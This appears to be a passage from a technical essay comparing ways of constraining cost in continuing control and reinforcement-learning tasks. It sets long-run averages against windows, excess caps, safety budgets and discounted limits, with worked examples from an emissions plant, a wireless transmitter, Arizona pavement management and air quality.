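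Handling several costs with separate limits is much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a game in which an opponent makes a series of choices, each of which opens a window for one of two costs. The controller must remember the whole series because it later has to respond to each choice with the matching move. With 20 costs and 10 choices, it needs at least 1,024 memory states. In general, computing time and memory can both grow exponentially.

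### Running averages and total excess

Instead of looking at windows, a designer can limit the running average at every time from the start:

(c₁ + … + c_T) / T ≤ d for every T ≥ 1

The plant must then be clean in its first hour, and its first dirty hour can't come before hour 10. After that, dirty hours at 20, 30 and so on keep the running average at or below 0.1. Shifting the schedule so that the dirty hours fall at 1, 11 and 21 breaks the limit in the first hour. To avoid being so strict about the opening, the designer can allow a fixed excess b:

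c₁ + … + c_T ≤ dT + b for every T ≥ 1

This is the allowance that limited the discounting plant to 111 dirty hours at the start. It caps the running average after T hours at d + b/T. With d = 0.1 and b = 100, the cap is 0.2 after 1,000 hours and 0.11 after 10,000. Setting b = 0 gives the running-average limit.

Both rules limit the start of the run more than what comes later. A plant that runs clean for ten years saves up an allowance of 8,760 dirty hours. It can then run dirty for 9,733 hours without a break, or about 13 months, before its running average reaches 0.1. To prevent this, the designer can apply the cap to every interval instead of only to those that start at the first step:

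c_k + … + c_T ≤ d(T − k + 1) + b for all k ≤ T

The plant can now run dirty for at most 111 hours in a row, however long it has been clean. The controller needs to store only the current debt, which starts at 0 and becomes max(0, debt + c − d) after each step. The cap holds as long as the debt stays at or below b. With b = 9, the longest dirty spell is 10 hours and any 100 hours contain at most 19 dirty ones, just as in the direct window condition with w = 100.

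Randomizing is easier to combine with a cap on excess than with a window. If the plant runs dirty with probability 0.1 each hour, its excess eventually passes any cap. If it lowers the probability to 0.09, the chance that its excess since the start ever passes 100 is less than one in a billion. This lowers its average reward by 0.01 an hour.

### Safety budgets

A controller can enforce these caps on every run by storing the remaining allowance, z, in the state. Sootla and colleagues used this approach in reinforcement learning. As Yu and colleagues describe it in their paper on state augmentation, the reward is unchanged while z is zero or more, and becomes minus infinity once z is negative. A policy with a finite expected reward must therefore keep z at zero or above with probability one.

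For the plant, z can start at 100 and change by 0.1 − c each hour, so it rises by 0.1 in a clean hour and falls by 0.9 in a dirty one. Keeping z at or above zero is the same as keeping the total cost within 0.1T + 100. Also preventing z from rising above 100 gives the cap on every interval. With z in steps of 0.1, the plant then has 1,001 states instead of one, so a rule that depends only on the current state can prescribe different actions when the budget is full and when it is empty.

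The infinite penalty works only if the controller can always avoid it. The plant's controller can do so by running clean once its budget is nearly gone, but the pump's controller can't. A repair that lasts 130 hours would exceed a budget of 100, and because such a repair has a tiny but positive probability, every policy has an expected reward of minus infinity. Expected reward then can't be used to rank the policies. The finite penalty that Yu and colleagues use avoids this problem, but it lets the controller exceed the budget when the reward is large enough.

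### Discounted cost limits

A discounted limit weights the cost of step t by β^(t−1), for some β below 1:

(1 − β)(c₁ + βc₂ + β²c₃ + …) ≤ d

The factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to one, so a plant with a cost of 0.1 every hour has a discounted average of 0.1. Early costs have the largest weights, and later clean hours cannot reduce their contribution. With β = 0.999, N dirty hours at the start contribute 1 − 0.999^N, so under a limit of 0.1 the plant can begin with at most 105 of them, even if it is clean forever afterwards.

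A discounted constraint is weak against late violations. Yu and colleagues note, citing work by Agnihotri and colleagues, that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average. If the plant runs clean for its first 2,302 hours (about three months) and dirty forever after, its discounted average cost is 0.999^2302, or just under 0.1, so it satisfies the limit even though its long-run average cost is 1.

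A controller that maximizes long-run average reward under this limit would do that and earn 2 an hour. This reverses the earlier problem, where a discounted reward and a long-run average cost limit favored early violations. In both cases the controller times its violations so that they count toward the reward but not toward the cost.

The designer can close the gap by requiring the discounted average of all future costs to be at most d from every step onward, not only from the first. Adding these limits over the first T steps bounds the total cost by dT + βd/(1 − β). For the plant with β = 0.999, the last term is 99.9, so the stricter rule also keeps the total excess below 100.

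### The constraints on the same cost streams

These limits reduce the plant owner's discounted reward by very different amounts. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the owner earns 100 under the per-step limit, about 110 under the running-average limit, and 115 with a 100-hour window. A discounted cost limit with β = 0.999 allows about 165, and an excess cap of 100 allows about 170. Under the long-run average constraint, or under a prefix-independent window, the owner can get as close to 200 as desired.

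The table below applies each constraint to four streams of costs, with d = 0.1, w = 100, b = 100 and β = 0.999:

- Dirty opening: dirty for the first 1,000 hours, then at hours 1,010, 1,020 and so on.
- One in ten: dirty at hours 10, 20, 30 and so on.
- Growing spells: dirty for k hours from hour k³.
- Single cost: 1,000 in the first hour and nothing afterwards.

For a failure, the entry gives the first hour at which the record proves a breach, or the discounted average.

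| Constraint | Dirty opening | One in ten | Growing spells | Single cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Passes (0.1) | Passes (0.1) | Passes (0) | Passes (0) |
| Every step | Fails, hour 1 | Fails, hour 10 | Fails, hour 1 | Fails, hour 1 |
| Every window of exactly 100 hours | Fails, hour 11 | Passes (10 dirty hours in each) | Fails, hour 221 | Fails, hour 1 |
| Direct, closing within 100 hours | Fails, hour 11 | Passes (all close within 10) | Fails, hour 1,341 | Fails, hour 1 |
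| Prefix-independent, closing within 100 hours | Passes | Passes | Fails, but no record proves it | Passes |
| Running average at every hour | Fails, hour 1 | Passes (at most 0.1) | Fails, hour 1 | Fails, hour 1 |
| Excess cap from the start | Fails, hour 112 | Passes (at most 0) | Passes (at most 3.3) | Fails, hour 1 |
| Excess cap on every interval | Fails, hour 112 | Passes (at most 0.9) | Fails, hour 1,405,039 | Fails, hour 1 |
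| Discounted cost | Fails (0.669) | Passes (0.0996) | Passes (0.045) | Fails (1.000) |

Four constraints accept one dirty hour in ten and reject the other three streams: the two kinds of direct window, the running-average limit and the excess cap on every interval. The growing spells breach the exact window within ten days, when they are only six hours long. They take 160 years to breach the cap on every interval, because it allows any spell of up to 111 hours.

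## Which continuing tasks the average suits

Most constraints that limit early violations require an extra number that the long-run average does not, such as a window length, an allowance for excess or a discount factor. Supporters of the average argue that in a continuing task, which has no natural end, the designer has no basis for choosing that number. Whether this justifies ignoring early violations depends on how harm depends on cost and on how long the system runs.

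### The case for the average

Solms separates systems by how long they operate. If a system has a known end, the designer can minimize its total cost. If the operating time is unbounded or unknown, the total is usually infinite and can't be used to rank policies, so the designer has to discount the costs or average them. Yu and colleagues, citing Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, hold that the average describes continuing tasks directly. The system runs without resets, and the designer doesn't have to choose a last step or a discount factor.

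Both choices can distort the result. A controller that plans for an arbitrary last step has no reason to maintain its equipment just before that step. A discount factor makes the result depend on where the system starts. The invented pump, for example, incurs a cost of 1 for each hour under repair and has a limit of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 an hour and weights that add up to one, its discounted average cost is 0.141 if it starts in working order and 0.297 if it starts under repair, so it meets a discounted limit of 0.2 only when it starts in working order. Its long-run average cost is 1/6 from either starting state.

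Solms also argues that whoever is responsible for a system probably cares about one figure for the whole system, and not about a separate figure for every starting state. One way to get such a figure is to weight the starting states by the policy's stationary distribution. For the pump this gives

5/6 × 0.141 + 1/6 × 0.297 = 1/6

which is the long-run average again. The same thing happens with any discount factor. A chain that starts from its stationary distribution has the same expected cost g at every step, and a weighted average of identical numbers is g whatever the weights are. On this view the discount factor does no work in a continuing task, so the designer may as well drop it.

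The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the system has already settled, so it isn't a reason to ignore the opening period. For example, it leaves out the pump's rough installation, which cost 1,000.

### The control engineers' objection

Reinhardt and colleagues object that averaging makes transients irrelevant, and they illustrate the criteria with a simple energy store. Its owner buys energy at 2 per unit and sells it at 1. Emptying a full store earns the owner 1 unit of money, but only once, so it adds nothing to the long-run average.

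Judging by their own figures, discounting often doesn't change much either. They conclude that long-lasting engineering systems generally have discount factors very close to one. With their hourly factor of about 0.999998, the first 1,000 hours carry only 0.2 per cent of the total weight. A rough installation of the pump would add about 0.002 to its discounted average cost of roughly 0.167, keeping that cost well within the limit of 0.2.

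Careful installation still lowers the discounted cost by nearly the full 1,000, though, so minimizing that cost would favour it, whereas minimizing the average would favour neither option. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the average as an objective than to the average as a limit. For a long-lived system, replacing an average limit with a discounted one rules out a bad opening only if the opening is very long or its costs are very high.

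### When an average limit is sound

How long is long enough? Suppose a system runs for L steps. Its controller violates the limit for the first N steps, and the system then takes R steps on average to recover, after which it costs g per step on average. If every cost lies between 0 and C, then

expected average over L steps ≤ g + C(N + R)/L

Running the system for at least C(N + R)/m steps guarantees that the opening adds no more than a margin m to the average. For the plant with 1,000 dirty opening hours and a margin of 0.01, this gives 100,000 hours, somewhat more than the 90,000 the plant actually needs.

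The formula contains three of the conditions for relying on an average. Single costs need a bound C, the system has to recover in a reasonable time R, and its life L must be long compared with C(N + R). The constraint leaves N entirely to the controller, so a designer needs a separate reason to expect N to be small, such as a stationary policy that has no access to the system's age, or an early cap.

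The remaining condition is that total cost must determine how much harm people suffer, because the formula protects them only by limiting that total. Costs must be additive, and a unit of cost must do the same damage whenever it occurs. A designer can check this by imagining that all the permitted cost arrives in one spell. If that would be worse than spreading it out, the average misses some of the harm.

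### Queues and transmitters

Communication links come close to meeting all of these conditions. Yu and colleagues give the example of wireless transmission, where a controller minimizes average power subject to a limit on average delay.

An invented transmitter shows how the two averages trade off. Time is divided into one-millisecond slots. In each slot, a packet arrives with probability 0.4, and the transmitter can send at most one packet. The channel is good in half the slots, at random. Sending a packet takes 1 unit of energy in a good slot and 4 in a bad one. The controller always sends in good slots if it has a packet, so it only has to decide how many packets must be waiting before it sends in a bad slot.

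| Packets needed before sending in a bad slot | Average delay, slots | Average energy per slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never waits) | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 0.474 |
| Never sends in a bad slot | 5.00 | 0.400 |

A packet's delay is the number of slots it waits after the one in which it arrives. Each waiting packet adds one slot of delay per slot, so the average delay is the average number of packets waiting divided by the arrival rate of 0.4. Limiting the average delay to two slots is therefore the same as limiting the average number waiting to 0.8.

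With this limit, the highest feasible threshold is three. The controller can use slightly less energy by randomizing when exactly three packets are waiting in a bad slot. If it sends with probability 0.66 in that case, and always sends when more are waiting, the average delay is exactly two slots and the energy falls to 0.514.

Now suppose the link has been down and starts with a full buffer of 1,000 packets. With a threshold of three, the controller sends in every slot until the backlog is gone, which takes about 1.7 seconds. The running average of waiting packets takes about 3.7 hours to fall to the limit, because so many packets waited at the start. Over a year, however, the backlog raises the average by less than 0.00003, because the cost is bounded, the link recovers quickly, and a year contains more than 30 billion slots.

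Whether the harm condition holds depends on what the packets are for. During the recovery, some packets wait for up to a second. That hardly affects a file transfer that takes an hour, but a second of silence interrupts a phone call, and delivering later packets early doesn't undo the interruption. For calls, the designer should limit the delay of each packet or the number of late packets in a short window.

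The average energy limit suits a transmitter on mains power, whose owner pays for the total energy used. A cap on total excess better describes a transmitter with a solar-charged battery, because the battery can cover a gap between use and charging only up to its capacity.

Small differences between averages may also be hard to detect in practice. Solms simulated a queue in which a controller decides whether to admit new arrivals, and found that theoretically optimal policies don't always have a statistically significant advantage. A designer who gives up early protection for a slightly better long-run average may never notice the gain.

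### Arizona's highways

*Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems* (Medury and Madanat, 2013) describes Arizona's pavement system as one of the first uses of MDPs in managing infrastructure. The system's standards resemble long-run averages but work differently.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983) describes the design. The state divided its highways into one-mile segments and sorted them into nine categories by traffic and climate. Within each category, a segment was in one of 120 condition states, defined by its roughness, cracking, recent change in cracking and expected time until the first crack after a repair. Engineers could choose from 17 treatments, from routine maintenance to recycling the pavement at 6.30 dollars a square yard.

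For each condition and treatment, the model used past data to estimate a road segment's condition a year later. In a simplified illustration, 1,000 miles in the same condition get the same treatment, and a year later 800 of them are in one condition, 195 in another and 5 in a third. The program then calculated the cheapest mix of treatments that met standards for the share of roads in acceptable and unacceptable condition. *20/30 Hindsight*, a 1996 retrospective on the system, describes this cost minimization as a linear program.

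The standards for roads other than interstates depended on daily traffic:

| Vehicles per day | Acceptable roughness, at least | Unacceptable roughness, at most | Acceptable cracking, at least | Unacceptable cracking, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 50% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 60% | 15% | 70% | 20% |
| Over 10,000 | 80% | 5% | 80% | 10% |

The Federal Highway Administration reports that the predicted conditions had to meet these standards in each year of a five-year programme. Each percentage is an average over roads in a single year, so good roads in 1990 could not make up for bad ones in 1982.

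Suppose a network has the same limit on unacceptable roughness for quiet roads, 25 per cent. At first 40 per cent of the roads are in unacceptable condition, and repairs close a fifth of the remaining gap each year. The long-run average is exactly 25 per cent, so the network meets a long-run limit. But the average is 35 per cent over the first five years and still about 28 per cent over the first 26. If the limit applied to each year separately, the plan would fail in the first year.

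Arizona mostly avoided this problem by setting targets close to the existing condition of its roads. Its managers found that the network was generally in good condition and based the standards on the distribution of road conditions in 1980. They then had to maintain that level rather than improve the roads over a long period. A state with worse roads would have needed to decide how fast to improve them, which a long-run average does not specify.

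*A Statewide Pavement Management System* forecast that the system would save another 101 million dollars in the four years after its first year. That is a large sum for a state that planned to spend about 282 million dollars on pavement preservation in fiscal years 1983 to 1987.

An average over roads can also hide harm. A limit of 5 per cent on unacceptable roughness allows the same mile to be in bad condition every year, so the same residents could always have a bad road. The program could recommend a treatment for some fraction of the miles in a given condition, and Medury and Madanat point out that engineers then had to turn these randomized policies into decisions about particular roads. In Arizona, the design branch worked out its own treatment for each segment selected for major work, without seeing the program's choice, and the materials section reconciled the two.

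Medury and Madanat's main concern is the disruption that roadworks cause, and the disruption from closing several roads isn't simply the sum of the disruption from closing each one. Closing any one of four road segments in series blocks the route, but if the segments are in parallel, traffic can use the others. Closing four parallel roads one after another causes some delay, while closing all four together cuts the connection, even though the average number of closed roads over the period may be the same.

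### Polluted air and poisons

Air-quality rules often pair a limit on the annual mean with a limit for a single day. A hypothetical city might allow an annual mean of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre and a daily maximum of 30. A month of smoke at 90 followed by eleven clean months at 2 gives an annual mean of about 9, which meets the annual limit, but the first smoky day breaks the daily one. A constant haze of 20 meets the daily limit but breaks the annual one. The daily limit protects people from short, severe episodes, and the annual limit protects them from steady exposure.

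Both averages cover finite periods, so inspectors can prove a breach of either by the end of the year. Under a long-run limit of 10 alone, the city could spend ten years at 40 and still comply by staying at 10 forever after. Someone who lived there only during those ten years would breathe air at four times the limit and get none of the cleaner air that followed. Exposure in different decades is interchangeable only to a planner who adds up harm across the whole population, regardless of who suffers it. Even that planner has to accept the extra harm of the first ten years as a finite loss.

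A limit on the long-run average fails more clearly for poisons with a threshold. Suppose the body eliminates half of a substance each day and can tolerate up to 6 units at a time. A daily dose of 1 unit never brings the amount in the body above 2. A dose of 10 units every tenth day has the same average but exceeds the threshold each time. A single dose of 10 units with nothing afterwards also exceeds the threshold, yet its long-run average is zero.

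The designer can partly fix this by changing the cost. Suppose the state includes the amount in the body, and a day has a cost of 1 if it begins with more than 6 units there after the dose. The daily dose then has an average cost of 0, and the ten-day schedule has an average cost of 0.1. The single large dose still does not affect the average unless it is fatal and the designer assigns a cost to every day after the death, as with the ruptured tank.

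### Deployments that end

Arizona first used its optimization model in 1980. *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System* (Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet, 2006) describes its replacement, which the state wanted because the old software didn't support maintenance operations. The model worked in one-year steps, so it would have made only about 26 rounds of decisions even if it had run unchanged from 1980 to 2006. The state changed the standards as early as 1981, when it separated interstates from other roads, and it updated the costs every year. For this system, assuming an infinite run was a convenient way to calculate a policy, but no policy was used for long enough to approximate an infinite run.

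If an owner replaces a system before its average settles, a long-run limit on that system mostly constrains what it would have done later. Take the warm-up machine that costs 1 an hour for 1,000 hours on average and 0.05 an hour after that, with a limit of 0.1. Suppose the owner regularly replaces it with a new machine that has to warm up again:

| Owner replaces the machine | Expected average cost per hour |
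|---|---|
| Every month (730 hours) | 0.724 |
| Every year | 0.158 |
| Every 5 years | 0.072 |
| Every 20 years | 0.055 |
| Never | 0.050 |

With yearly replacement, every machine meets the limit in the model, but the owner's actual costs are more than 50% above it. The error is in the model, which treats warming up as a transient state even though the owner returns to it every year. If the designer includes replacement in the model, warming up becomes recurrent and the long-run average is 0.158, which correctly fails the limit. The average can therefore suit a sequence of short deployments even when it doesn't suit any one of them, provided the harm adds up across the sequence.

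The replacement date is often uncertain. The plant with 1,000 dirty opening hours exceeded its limit only slightly when its lifetime was random, with a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. But about 1.8 per cent of such plants close within their first year, and each of those averages more than 0.2 over its life. An owner of many plants may accept that, but the neighbours of a plant that closed early lived through only its worst period.

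Resets especially weaken the guarantees of controllers that learn. Suppose a learner has a violation bound of order √T, like that of Yu and colleagues. If the T steps are split into n equal deployments, and the learner starts each one with no memory of the others, the bounds add up to n × √(T/n) = √(nT). The permitted violation per step then depends only on the length of one deployment, so it no longer shrinks as T grows. With the earlier illustrative bound of 50√T and a reset every 10,000 steps, the guarantee permits an average violation of 0.5 per step however many deployments follow. Keeping the learned transition counts from one deployment to the next would avoid much of this, as long as the new system behaves like the old one.
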